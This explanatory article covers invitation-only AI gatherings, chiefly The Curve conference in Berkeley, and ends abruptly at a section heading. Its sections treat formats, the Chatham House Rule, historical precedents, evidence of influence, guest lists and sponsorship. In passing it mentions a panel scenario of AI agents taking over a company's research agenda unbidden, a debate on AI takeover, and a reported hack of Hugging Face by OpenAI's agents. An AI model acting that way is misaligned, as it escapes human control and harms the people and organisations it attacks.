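# Invitation-only AI gatherings: who attends, and what influence they have had on policy and research

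## What these gatherings are

Invitation-only AI gatherings are meetings about AI whose organisers choose who can attend. Since the mid-2010s, they have brought together AI company staff, safety researchers, legislators, funders, journalists and others with a stake in the technology for an evening, a day or a weekend. Some guests later wrote laws or changed what they worked on, but people disagree about how much the meetings contributed to this.

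The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, California, is among the best documented of these gatherings because so many guests write about it afterwards. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit, hosts it at Lighthaven, which the writer Eli Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes as a cluster of houses converted into small conference spaces, many about the size of a living room. The first conference, in 2024, drew 220 people, according to the institute's *The Curve 2025* (2025). About 350 attended the next year.

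The 2026 edition ran from the afternoon of Friday 2 October to Sunday evening. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) recalls a kitchen full of free snacks and protein powder, lab employees and researchers with a median age of around 30, and a mood that was friendly on the surface with a good deal of dread underneath. One panel dealt with recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors. It opened with a scenario in which AI agents set a company's research agenda by the end of 2027 without anyone having clearly decided to let them. In another room, Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, tried to define the least capable system that would still count as superintelligence.

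Much of the weekend happens outside the sessions. The convenor, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, encourages guests on its *The Curve* page to skip sessions and talk to each other, and supplies a roster to help them find the people they most need to meet. Most talks are followed by office hours with the speaker, and the building stays open all night. There are also staged debates, such as one in 2025 between the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and the journalist Timothy B. Lee over whether intelligence alone would let an AI system take over the world. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, Toner recalls kneeling at a firepit that year with a marshmallow skewer while following two conversations, one about whether bears can juggle and the other about a researcher's plan for safe superintelligence.

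A *private gathering* is a meeting whose organisers choose who may attend, either by inviting people or by selecting from applicants. The host of The Curve, for example, calls it invitation-only but also takes applications, including from journalists. The *convenor* is the person or organisation that calls the meeting, picks the guests and sets the programme.

A private gathering normally has no reviewed papers and no transcript, unlike an academic conference or a government hearing. At an academic conference, researchers submit papers, peer reviews largely determine who presents, and anyone can read the papers afterwards. At a government hearing, a committee calls witnesses and their statements go on a public record, so critics can check years later who told legislators what. Trade shows sell tickets to anyone. AI Engineer's *Schedule* listed 566 sessions over four days for the 2026 AI Engineer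 World's Fair in San Francisco, and the whole programme was put online as downloadable data. The distinction between private and public meetings is not always clear in practice, since The Curve publishes a list of speakers and posts videos of some of its sessions.

### The main forms

Mixed weekend conferences bring people from opposing camps into one building for two or three days and leave much of the time unscheduled. After The Curve in 2025, Sabrina Ross, who works on AI policy at Meta, wrote that she had talked with someone convinced that AI agents are the future of education and, moments later, with the head of a national teachers' union. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held early conferences of this kind in 2015 and 2017.

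Policy workshops are smaller and more narrowly focused. A group takes one question, such as who should be liable when an AI system does harm, and tries to produce a memo or a draft clause. The Ashby Workshops, which are part of the history of the California bill SB 813, are one example. Guests need not be policy specialists. The attendee list for the 2025 edition of IWORD, a workshop on rethinking democracy, includes political scientists, law professors, an OpenAI employee, a digital-rights campaigner and a couple of science fiction writers.

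The guests at technical workshops are mostly researchers, who bring unfinished work. Workshops on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, appeal to researchers because employees of rival companies can compare methods before anything is ready to publish. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has run a series of these workshops since 2023. Any effect is likely to appear much later, as a joint paper or a change in what someone works on.

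A private dinner may have a dozen guests and no programme. The host might seat a legislator among engineers and funders. Dinners cost little and are easy to repeat, so the same people may meet every month. They are also the hardest form of gathering to study, because the only evidence is often a calendar entry and what the guests remember. The best-known ones took place in San Francisco before SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models.

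Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track II, bring together citizens of rival states who do not formally represent their governments. A retired general or a computer scientist can propose an idea and later withdraw it without committing anyone, then brief officials at home. American and Soviet scientists talked about nuclear weapons in this way from the 1950s. Chinese and Western AI scientists have held similar talks since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which usually end with a joint public statement.

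### The Chatham House Rule

Many of these meetings use the Chatham House Rule, a confidentiality rule named after a London institute for international affairs. The rule dates from 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from RFF, an American research institute. As published by Chatham House, it can cover all or part of a meeting. Participants "are free to use the information received", but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or any other participant.

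Under the Chatham House Rule, a guest may repeat an argument, publish it or put it in a bill, but may not reveal who made it, which company the speaker works for, or who else was in the room. The Rule does not make the conversation secret, though people often think it does. When a convenor wants something stricter, Chatham House itself holds the event off the record.

The journalist Casey Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers at the 2026 Curve had said it may be necessary to limit how intelligent future AI systems are allowed to become. He thought the apparent agreement was news, but the Rule barred him from identifying the speakers. His readers therefore cannot tell whether they were campaigners or lab executives, and only the executives could act on the idea. Pariser, under the same restriction, offered to name anyone who wanted credit for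 a remark.

### Two precedents

People who defend or criticise private AI meetings often reach for two older ones.

In August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their proposal for a "2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, John McCarthy later recalled that he chose the name to "nail the flag to the mast" after being disappointed by how few papers in a volume he had worked on dealt with intelligent machines. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by Brian Bloomfield, he added that he wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and to avoid having to either follow or fight its founder, Norbert Wiener.

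The 1956 Dartmouth summer project followed its plan only loosely, and the foundation gave half the money requested. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history by Grace Solomonoff, relies mainly on the notes of Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants. His attendance list has twenty entries, including one identified only as someone's friend, but only three to eight people came on a given day and only three men stayed for the full eight weeks. The group never produced a joint publication. McCarthy said this was because the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". He thought the main result was the concept of AI as a branch of science.

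Some smaller ideas from the meeting did spread. Marvin Minsky described a program for proving theorems in geometry, and Nathaniel Rochester took the idea back to IBM and assigned it to a new employee, with McCarthy as consultant. Flaws in the programming language that came out of this work led McCarthy to propose Lisp in 1958, which AI researchers used for decades.

Everyone on the attendance list for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop was a man. Gloria Minsky, Marvin's wife, sat in on some sessions but is not listed. Wiener is not listed either, though that does not prove that the organisers excluded him. *AI was born at a US summer camp 68 years ago* (Peter, 2024) points out that the participants spent little time on ethics. In October 2026, Dartmouth's *What Must Remain Human?* conference took up some of the ethical questions they had neglected, such as who is accountable when AI fails.

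The other precedent comes from biology. By the early 1970s scientists could splice DNA from one organism into another, and some of them worried about accidentally creating new germs. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. They recommended that laboratories match their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and avoid a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines, which were binding on the researchers it funded. The Future of Life Institute chose the same conference centre for its 2017 meeting on AI.

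Nearly all the participants at Asilomar were scientists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. Nobody spoke for laboratory technicians or for people who lived near the laboratories, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the programme. The next year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings where residents could speak about a planned Harvard laboratory, and it halted the riskier work in the city for several months.

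### Three grades of evidence for influence

It is hard to tell how much the private meeting at Asilomar shaped public rules on recombinant DNA. The National Institutes of Health had set up its advisory committee on the subject in October 1974, four months before the meeting, so some kind of guidelines were probably coming anyway. The same difficulty comes up with every AI gathering.

Suppose twelve state legislators attend a weekend workshop in March. An engineer there proposes requiring AI companies to report serious accidents to the state within 72 hours. In September, one of the twelve introduces a bill with a 72-hour reporting rule.

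*Testimony* is a participant's own account of a gathering's influence. For example, a legislator might tell a reporter that she got an idea at a workshop. She is in a good position to know, but people misremember where they first heard things, and guests tend to speak well of their hosts. Most of what guests have published about The Curve is testimony, and some of it is only about intentions. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wrote in Second Thoughts, a newsletter tied to the conference's host, that she had heard dozens of concrete ideas there and hoped to work them into training for union members. Finding out whether she did would require checking the training materials.

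A *paper trail* is a set of documents that show an idea passing from the meeting into a text. In the example, the workshop's notes contain the proposal, an aide attaches the notes to an email in April, and the June draft of the bill repeats their wording. The number 72 alone would be very weak evidence, because European data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a breach, and the engineer and the legislator could both have taken it from there. An odd exemption that appeared in the notes, then in the bill, and nowhere earlier would be far stronger evidence. Even so, the documents only show how the idea reached the bill. It might have got there another way without the workshop.

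*Comparison* deals with that last problem by checking what happened to similar people or events without the meeting. The comparison group could be twelve other legislators who did not attend but had similar committee seats and a similar record of interest in AI. If three guests and three non-guests introduce such bills, the workshop probably added little, even if sincere testimony and a clear paper trail suggest otherwise. If three guests and no non-guests do, the workshop looks better, though chance alone would put all three bills on the guests' side about one time in nine. Convenors also tend to invite people who already care about the subject, which tilts the result in the workshop's favour. Having the convenor draw lots for the places would give the cleanest comparison.

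*Agenda-setting* is influence over which questions and options get considered, rather than over the final decision. If the legislature debates the 72-hour rule for a month and then votes it down, the workshop may have set part of the agenda without affecting the law. Newton's report from The Curve describes agenda-setting at most, since it is about an idea being discussed among people who might later be able to act on it.

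Supporters think these gatherings help because people who know each other only as opponents can trade information in private and find agreements they would not reach in public. Critics think the gatherings give too much say to a few unelected people whom a convenor happened to pick. Sceptics think they change little, since most guests arrive with their minds made up and the laws and research would have been much the same without the gatherings.

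## Who is invited, who chooses and who pays

Rachel Weinberg founded The Curve and ran the first edition in November 2024, before the Golden Gate Institute for AI existed. She knew the venue, Lighthaven, from working on Manifest, a forecasting festival held there that June. She had also co-founded Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. In an early pitch to sponsors of The Curve, the organisers wrote that the "vast majority" of guests would come by invitation. They expected advocates of safety, slowing down, open-source AI and faster progress. They planned for 150 people, and 220 came.

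The following year Weinberg set up the institute with Steve Newman, whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who had run a venture fund and a consulting practice for nonprofits. Newman explained his reasons in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*. A group of forecasters had just published a scenario in which superintelligence could arrive within three years, while two researchers, equally well qualified, put human-level AI 30 years away. After four decades in technology he could not reconcile the two views, and he thought that bringing such people together would help. Newman became chairman and president, Stinebrickner-Kauffman chief executive, and Weinberg director of events.

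The institute and Manifund planned the second edition for 250 people, and about 350 attended. The institute was the only named host of the third, in October 2026. Pariser put attendance at "a few hundred".

### From safety versus speed to Washington meets San Francisco

Guests described the conference differently in its second year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Bending The Curve* (2025) that the first year's billing was "doomers vs. accelerationists", meaning people who fear an AI catastrophe against people who want the technology to move faster. For the second year he borrowed the phrase "a mix of DC and SF types" from Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI.

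Mowshowitz took the phrase from Lambert, so their accounts are closer to one observation than two. The convenor's advertising also supports them, though. The 2024 pitch to sponsors mentioned policy analysts but not officials or unions. The 2025 call for applications added government officials. By 2026 the Golden Gate Institute for AI told people to expect policymakers and labour leaders, and its short description of the guests no longer mentioned open-source advocates.

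Leicht reported in *A Coalition For The Future* that federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, dominated many of the private conversations in 2025. Under the bargain being discussed, safety advocates would get federal rules for the most capable models, and those who wanted faster progress would get rid of the state AI laws they disliked. Old divisions remained, and Leicht noted that many of the guests remembered being on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047 a year earlier.

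### Counting the 2026 speakers

The institute published the names and employers of 88 speakers for the 2026 edition. The table sorts them by employer. People with two jobs appear under the one listed first, and the shares are rounded.

| Employer | Speakers | Share | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think tanks, campaigns and policy nonprofits | 26 | 30% | Helen Toner, Amy Kremer |
| Universities | 13 | 15% | Gillian Hadfield, Tyler Cowen |
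| Media and independent writers | 11 | 13% | Casey Newton, Ken Liu |
| Frontier labs | 10 | 11% | Jared Kaplan, Noam Brown |
| Foundations and investors | 7 | 8% | Alexander Berger, Matt Perault |
| State government | 5 | 6% | Alex Bores, Margaret Busse |
| Federal government | 2 | 2% | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs |
| Labour | 2 | 2% | April Verrett, Lauren McFerran |
| Open source | 1 | 1% | Irene Solaiman |
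| Hardware | 0 | 0% | |
| Other companies, research groups, charities and individuals | 11 | 13% | John Schulman, Nick Allardice |

The 26 people whose job is to argue about AI policy outnumbered lab employees by more than two to one, and they did not share a position. They included representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, the Abundance Institute, which generally argues for lighter regulation, and a parents' group. Two people came from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and two from Fathom, the group behind the Ashby Workshops.

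Of the ten lab speakers, five worked for Anthropic, three for Google DeepMind and two for OpenAI. None worked for Meta, Microsoft or xAI, although a policy director from Meta had attended the year before.

The five state officials came from four states:

- Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly
- Nichols Silbersack, deputy policy director for New York State
- Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's Department of Commerce
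- Michael Boyce, senior AI adviser to the State of Maryland
- Michael Hendrix, policy director for Governor Bill Lee of Tennessee

Nobody on the list worked for the state government of California, where the conference takes place and where most of the frontier labs have their headquarters. The two people listed from the federal government, Beyer and Jacobs, are both members of the House of Representatives.

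Some of these numbers depend on how people are classified. The table lists two people from the OpenAI Foundation, one of them a co-founder of OpenAI, as funders. Counting them with the labs instead would raise the labs' total to 12, or 14%. Two of the ten lab speakers are also professors, and counting them as academics would lower the labs' total to eight.

The table also understates how many speakers had worked at the labs or in the White House, because it lists their current employers. Schulman, in the last row, is another co-founder of OpenAI. Joshua Achiam appeared in 2026 as an independent, but a year earlier he had been OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Ben Buchanan, who was there as a professor at Johns Hopkins, had been President Biden's special adviser on AI.

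The list is weaker evidence about the guests as a whole. If attendance matched the previous year's 350, the 88 speakers would be about a quarter of the guests, and the list would not cover the other 262. If 40 of those 262 came from frontier labs, the labs' share of all guests, speakers included, would be 14%. If 100 did, it would be 31%. The published names are compatible with either figure. The higher one is perhaps more likely, since a conference has more reason to advertise members of Congress and novelists than young engineers, but this is a guess.

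The list was also unfinished. The Golden Gate Institute for AI promised "many more to come", and its home page named Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, who was not on the longer list. Neither was Ro Khanna, the congressman for much of Silicon Valley, though Pariser mentions a session with him. A name on the list is therefore fairly good evidence that someone planned to come, but people who were not listed may still have attended.

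Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* gives a similar list of 50 people from 2024 and 2025. Only nine of them are among the 88 speakers for 2026, and one of the nine, Divyansh Kaushik, had since moved from a consultancy to OpenAI. None of the 50 held state office in the US, which suggests that state officials are a recent addition, although this list is also a selection. It omits Sam Liccardo, a California congressman whom the organisers interviewed on stage in 2025.

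### Do chip founders come?

Neither the 88 speakers at The Curve in 2026 nor the 50 earlier guests include anyone from a company that makes AI chips, which suggests that chip founders do not attend. The people there who know most about hardware are those who study it. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, and the 2025 programme listed a talk by him on the geopolitics of AI infrastructure. Saif Khan, of the Institute for Progress, specialises in export controls, the rules that limit which chips American companies can sell abroad.

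Chips came up often. In 2025, Lambert heard many discussions of China's chip industry. Pariser reported general agreement that access to data centres would be a key source of power, and concluded that anyone who wanted to slow AI down would have to restrict either chips or the energy to run them. Chip companies would have an obvious interest in that conversation. Some may have had employees there who weren't speakers, but the public lists don't show any.

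Chip founders are easier to find at business events. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit, which the technology newsletter Newcomer scheduled for 12 November 2026 in San Francisco, listed Robert Wachen, a co-founder of the chip company Etched, as a speaker. Eight other speakers had signed up by the start of October, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (Renbarger, 2026, *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby*). All nine were founders or chief executives, but only Wachen came from a chip maker.

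Cerebral Valley also picks its audience from applicants, but its aim is to bring investors and company leaders together. Renbarger tells readers that "billion-dollar exits and nine-figure funding rounds" have come out of such meetings there. Founders paid $199, ordinary guests $1,299, and people in professional services or business development $2,999. These prices fit the event's aim, since the people most likely to be selling something paid 15 times as much as the founders they hoped to sell to. The chief executive of Fireworks AI, one of the sponsors, also appeared on stage.

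Chip founders therefore have a good reason to choose Cerebral Valley, where they can meet investors and customers, over The Curve, where they would debate export controls with people who are not potential buyers. This may explain the difference in attendance just as well as any decision by the organizers, and there is no public record of who was invited to The Curve but did not attend.

### FAR.AI's conference in Washington

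Hardware companies do attend a policy gathering when hardware is on the programme. In 2025 FAR.AI, which also runs the alignment workshops, started Technical Innovations for AI Policy, an annual conference in Washington that introduces technical experts to policymakers. The first, on 31 May and 1 June, drew more than 150 people, according to a press release in FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). The second, on 30 and 31 March 2026, drew over 200.

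Much of the first programme concerned chips. Bill Foster, a congressman from Illinois, presented legislation that would require AI chips to verify their location, so that smuggled ones could be found. Other sessions dealt with export controls, data centre security, and where the United States would find another 80 to 100 gigawatts of electricity. The 2026 edition covered chip security again and added using hardware to verify what an AI developer is doing.

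FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* (2026) names 22 speakers, including two from chip companies. Jack Mallery worked for Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and Dominic Rizzo founded zeroRISC, a start-up that works on secure chip designs. The Curve had none among 88. Companies that would have to build a location check into their products have a practical reason to attend when a congressman is proposing one.

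The Washington conference otherwise draws on much the same group of people as The Curve. FAR.AI's press release names six keynote speakers for 2025: Foster, Khan, Toner, Bores, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and the former congressman Brad Carson. All except Foster also appear on one of The Curve's lists. The three think tanks that helped organise the conference, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, each had at least one speaker at The Curve in 2026.

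This overlap makes influence harder to trace. If Bores heard an idea from Khan, it could have been in Washington in June, in Berkeley in October or over the phone in between, and a guest list from any one event would not show which.

### Open-source guests

Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, was the only speaker in 2026 whose employer is mainly known for open-source AI. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download. OpenAI's agents hacked the company earlier in the year, and Pariser describes the hack as a turning point in how people at the conference saw the risk of losing control of AI.

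Lambert filled a similar role in 2025. He gave a talk arguing that the United States was giving up its lead in open models to China, and the subject came up less than he had expected. People still asked him in earnest whether governments should ban open models. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, so he may have had a high standard for how much attention they deserved, but the presence of one open-source speaker among 88 is consistent with his account.

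### How guests get in

The Curve's organisers invite some people directly, others apply, and anyone can recommend a friend or colleague through a form. The last application deadline for 2026 was 9 September, and successful applicants normally had two weeks to buy a ticket. Journalists wear a press badge by default.

A few people get in by working. *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, is a first-person account by someone who received an email asking for help with conference operations. They kept the talks in one room running during the day, and in exchange could attend as a guest the rest of the time. They left with the phone numbers of many people they would not otherwise have met.

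The institute says it selects for a mix of views, expertise and "spheres of influence". It also looks for guests who all expect AI to transform society, are already trying to shape how that happens, excel in their field, and are open to learning from others. Choosing people who expect AI to be transformative narrows the range of opinion among guests.

A board at the 2025 conference shows how narrow the range of guests' views can be. Guests placed pins on a scale of how important AI would turn out to be, where level 8 stood for inventions like electricity, cars and the internet, level 9 for things like agriculture and fire, and level 10 for the rise of the human species. Most of the dozens of pins were at 10, and Mowshowitz counted only one at 8. The person who had set up the board then replied that they had placed that pin as an example, wrongly expecting some guests to place theirs lower.

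The board recorded only people who chose to take part, and some attendees were sceptics. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, spent a long session comparing views with a lead author of the three-year scenario. Still, the board showed no sign of a sizeable group who thought AI would matter about as much as the internet. People at The Curve differ mostly over what to do about a very powerful technology.

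### Tickets, sponsors and grants

Ticket prices in 2026 depended on the type of guest and how early they paid. Tickets cost $450 to $1,200 for individuals, $750 to $2,000 for people whose institution was paying, and $2,000 to $6,000 for "supporters" willing to subsidise the event. The price included seven meals. The institute offered discounts to people who could not afford the full price and, in rare cases, help with travel.

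Sponsors help to cover those discounts and in return get benefits, mainly time on the programme. The packages below come from a Golden Gate Institute for AI page that lists an expected attendance of about 250, which dates it to the planning of the 2025 edition.

| Package | Price | Number on offer | Session | Tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum | $80,000 | 1 | Main stage, prime time | 12 |
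| Gold | $40,000 | 3 | Second stage, prime time | 6 |
| Silver | $20,000 | 4 | One session | 3 |
| Bronze | $8,000 | Unlimited | None | 1 |

Every package except the cheapest also included an office-hours slot and an announcement on X. In 2024 the only standard package cost $10,000.

If the institute had sold every platinum, gold and silver package, it would have raised $280,000. Sponsors would have received eight sessions and 42 tickets, or about one place in six at a conference for 250. At the regular individual price for 2026, 350 people would bring in $210,000. These are list prices, and the institute was willing to tailor the packages, so the real income could have been quite different. Judging by these prices, though, sponsors could matter to the budget at least as much as guests.

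Buying a session gives a sponsor a little influence over the agenda. A company with $40,000 can put its preferred question in front of legislators and lab staff at a good time of day. How much influence it gains depends on details missing from the price list, such as whether the institute can turn down a topic and whether the audience knows that a sponsor paid for the slot. Guests can also skip a sponsored session, like any other.

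Foundations pay for part of the institute's work. The Packard Foundation's *Social Good Fund Inc* records a three-year grant of $450,000, beginning in 2026. The money goes through the Social Good Fund, a charity that receives grants on behalf of smaller projects. The grant is for "core support", so the institute can spend it on its newsletter or smaller events as well as on The Curve. The foundation lists it under democracy, rights and governance.

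Other funders come to the conference as guests. The 2026 speakers included the chief executives of Coefficient Giving, the James Irvine Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, along with a senior vice president of the Omidyar Network. The institute told potential sponsors that the people they would meet included grantmakers and venture capitalists, whom it described as "funding all this work". A researcher at a small nonprofit may therefore meet someone who could pay her salary next year, which gives her a good reason to attend and perhaps also a reason to be polite to the funders there.

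## The case for mixed private gatherings

Much of the published defence of these gatherings comes from people who run or attend The Curve. None of them sets out a formal argument, but their combined case is roughly as follows. Knowledge about AI is split between groups that seldom meet. When those groups write about each other in public, their audiences reward them for scoring points. In person and in small numbers, the same people say more and listen better, and once they know each other they can cooperate more easily later. Formal consultation is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Someone should therefore bring these people together for a weekend.

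Nearly all the evidence is testimony, and much of it is friendly. After the 2025 conference, the organisers asked a few guests for their reflections and published them in Second Thoughts, which also ran longer essays by Leicht and Pariser. Mowshowitz and Lambert wrote for their own readers.

### Knowledge in separate places

The Golden Gate Institute for AI compares everyone in the field to the blind men in the story who each touch one part of an elephant. According to Pariser, Steve Newman made a similar point when he opened the 2026 conference, telling guests that no one person could make sense of developments any more, and that fortunately there was more than one person there.

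Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called The Curve "a kind of focus dial on policymakers' binoculars" because it helps policy staff in Washington see what technologists in San Francisco see. He thought this gave the two groups a basis for acting together. He was most surprised by how much they still had to learn from each other and how easily they could talk.

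An exchange from 2025 shows what he may have had in mind. A senior lab official said that AI models now wrote 90% of the code at one frontier lab, and that automated agents were already replacing some entry-level technical workers. A legislator who heard only this might expect the same change across the economy within a year or two. But another guest told Pariser that the claim was misleading, because the jobs were rigid and well specified, and the labs know better than anyone how to adapt models to their own needs. Other companies would find such automation much harder, the guest said.

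Rival labs also learn about each other. In 2026 a friend of Pariser's at a major lab heard a competitor's alignment plan and was disappointed that it was much like their own lab's. The friend said all the labs had a plan for the next 14 months and nobody had a reasonable one after that. A regulator would want to know this, and a lab is unlikely to announce it publicly.

Lab employees also have gaps in their knowledge. Pariser heard some of them predict that something like gaming would replace work, and that people would license digital copies of themselves. He found many of these ideas interesting but thought they showed little sense of politics or history.

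One volunteer at the 2025 conference had assumed that policy people were out of touch, because policy proposals lag so far behind the technology, but found them much better informed than expected. The gap may therefore be smaller than the convenors think, at least for those interested enough to attend a weekend conference in Berkeley.

Other convenors start from the same idea. In *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences*, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes its event as part of an effort to foster dialogue across "divided intellectual communities". The speakers include Jason Crawford, who founded an institute to promote a culture of progress, and Amba Kak, who has worked on technology policy in the public interest for 15 years.

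### Point-scoring in public

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, published a piece on child safety the week before the 2025 conference. He worried that people would exploit the grief of families to pass laws that solved nothing. At The Curve, guests disagreed about how serious the problem was and what to do about it, but few of them took "cheap shots". He thought the debate outside the conference was moving towards whatever worked in a 30-second clip from a Senate hearing.

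The reception of one speech allows a rough comparison of the two settings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, closed the 2025 conference by describing a child who sees dark shapes in the bedroom at night, turns on the light, and finds that they really are monsters. The first questioner asked why he was building them if he was so afraid. Clark answered that Anthropic hoped to find the dangers early and publish them so that governments would act. He admitted that publishing them might expose the company to lawsuits.

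The speech later circulated in writing. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz listed one written response under "Some aim to divide" and followed it with an entry on better ways to disagree. The question in Berkeley was as pointed as anything online, but it got an answer. This is only weak evidence that the setting made the difference, because the people who replied online may not have been in the room, and the organisers had chosen guests partly for engaging constructively with others.

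Public writing about AI has also been civil at times. In *The AI Republic of Letters*, from May 2024, six months before the first Curve, Dean Ball praised the people he argued with. Ball is a policy writer who later worked in the White House. AHI, an American educational institute, quotes him as calling the AI debate "among the most elevated and nuanced" of his career in public policy. He was referring partly to podcasts and online posts, which he found overwrought at times but almost always well meant.

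Ball expected the debate to become less pleasant as more money and government involvement came in, and Leicht thinks it has. If they are right, the main problem is the higher stakes, and unpleasant writing is a symptom. A private weekend would give guests a two-day break from the problem but wouldn't solve it.

### What people say in small groups

The Curve has a separate track of talks under the Chatham House Rule, which the institute says lets speakers go beyond their public positions. Mowshowitz attended a 2025 session on AI policy in the executive branch. Everyone was careful and diplomatic, although he detected some polite versions of "what the hell are we doing?" One person said that if America lost on AI, it would probably be because it had too little electricity, had too few skilled people or sold away its advantage in chips. People make all of these points in public, so the Rule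 does not seem to have made speakers much more candid in that session.

He got more out of a session on the European Union's code of practice for frontier AI, where some of the information was new to him. He later told people involved that companies might ignore the rules when they were inconvenient, because the consequences were too weak. He also suggested how to improve the code's impact.

Nathan Lambert described a better example of listening in Interconnects. He spent a dinner explaining to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, why he expected AI progress to be fairly steady. Greenblatt restated the argument: better engineering tools would speed research up, the difficulty of adding more computing power would slow it down, and the two would roughly cancel out. They agreed about a lot, but Lambert felt that the summary left something out. He eventually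 decided that the missing factor was complexity, since AI systems now depend on so many tools and supporting products that each improvement takes more work. His forecast hardly changed over the weekend, but he could explain it better.

Meeting someone can also change people's opinion of them but not of their plans. Pariser came away from Clark's talk convinced that the people from Anthropic were sincere. He still thought their strategy was one of the wildest he had ever heard, and compared it to founding an oil company to get the oil industry regulated.

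### Why it helps to know your opponents

That kind of trust matters most when two sides want to make a deal, such as the 2025 proposal to trade federal safety rules for fewer state AI laws. Most of the guests Leicht met would have accepted that bargain if they could have enacted it themselves. But they doubted that the other side would honour it, and some wondered whether they could do better by tricking the other side first.

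Suppose both camps prefer the deal to another year of fighting, but each would be worst off if it made its concession and the other did not. Then neither will move first. It can help if members of the two camps know each other. A safety advocate can then call someone in the other camp to ask whether an offer is serious, and that person would risk their reputation by lying.

Several guests saw possible alliances. Clark thought Bay Area alignment researchers and the hard right might form a coalition, because both fear careless use of AI could badly damage society. Pariser reported that the most crowded session of the 2025 conference was an interview with Joe Allen, a Steve Bannon ally who opposes most AI.

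Sabrina Ross of Meta saw a similar pattern in the debate over transparency. People who fear AI want companies to disclose more so that outsiders can spot danger early, while optimists want more disclosure because it makes the public more willing to use the technology. The two groups could support the same disclosure rule without agreeing on the risk.

Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, came to persuade people to care about how much an AI assistant will know about its user. She had not expected so much agreement from leaders on both the left and the right. But she ended by asking whether their shared concerns could lead to shared solutions. Like Ross and Clark, she reported no actual agreement.

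### Faster than a consultation

Jedidah Isler, chief science officer at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote after the 2025 conference that AI was advancing far faster than "the speed of government", and that people could use gatherings like this one to work out what to do. By 2026 the guests felt much more urgency. Most of those Pariser spoke to thought that AI systems would begin taking over AI research in earnest within three to six months, unless something changed. If they were right, a three-month public consultation would take at least half the time available.

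But The Curve meets only once a year, which is slower than most consultations. It can speed up advice only through the contacts people make there, for example if a congressional aide meets a researcher in October and calls them in March. Governments can also get quick advice by hiring experts or phoning the labs, so the need for speed alone does not justify private gatherings.

Leicht expected AI politics to get uglier from 2026, and wanted the people already involved to agree on a framework "while they still can".

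### Leicht's coalition

Leicht thought a good weekend was not enough, because he feared that the guests would go home and join the larger political camps closest to their views. Safety advocates would become part of a general campaign for regulation, people worried about present harms would side with those who dislike technology altogether, and the optimists would defend faster progress regardless of the consequences. Each group would then have less influence, and the people who took AI most seriously would be spending their money fighting each other.

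He wanted them to form a lasting coalition instead, based on their shared belief that AI will transform society and could do a great deal of good. This meant neither side should make beating the other a main goal of its policy work. He also asked guests to think twice before using a political action committee, which raises money to influence elections, against someone "almost as optimistic about technology as yourself". Newman took a similar message about cooperation from Ball's (2025) essay *The Future and Its Friends*, published just after the conference. Ball sits on the institute's advisory board.

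Leicht finished his essay a few weeks later, when the signs were mixed. A public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence had confirmed many people's worst suspicions of the safety movement, and angry posts about Anthropic and a California AI law had confirmed safety advocates' worst suspicions of their opponents. But Sriram Krishnan, then at the White House, had written a thoughtful post about his disagreements with safety advocates. He asked, among other things, for more talks between people who expect rapid progress and sceptics such as Sayash Kapoor. The Curve had just hosted one such session, which lasted three hours.

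Leicht hoped to look back on the year as one of détente. By October 2026, Pariser found that slowing down the most advanced AI had become a much more mainstream position. More than 1,300 employees and leaders at the top labs had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to do it. These are signs of some convergence, but the conference may have contributed little to it. The Hugging Face hack had happened in the meantime, and an incident like that could bring rival camps closer on its own. One lab leader said the hack had substantially increased his fear of losing control.

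### What supporters concede

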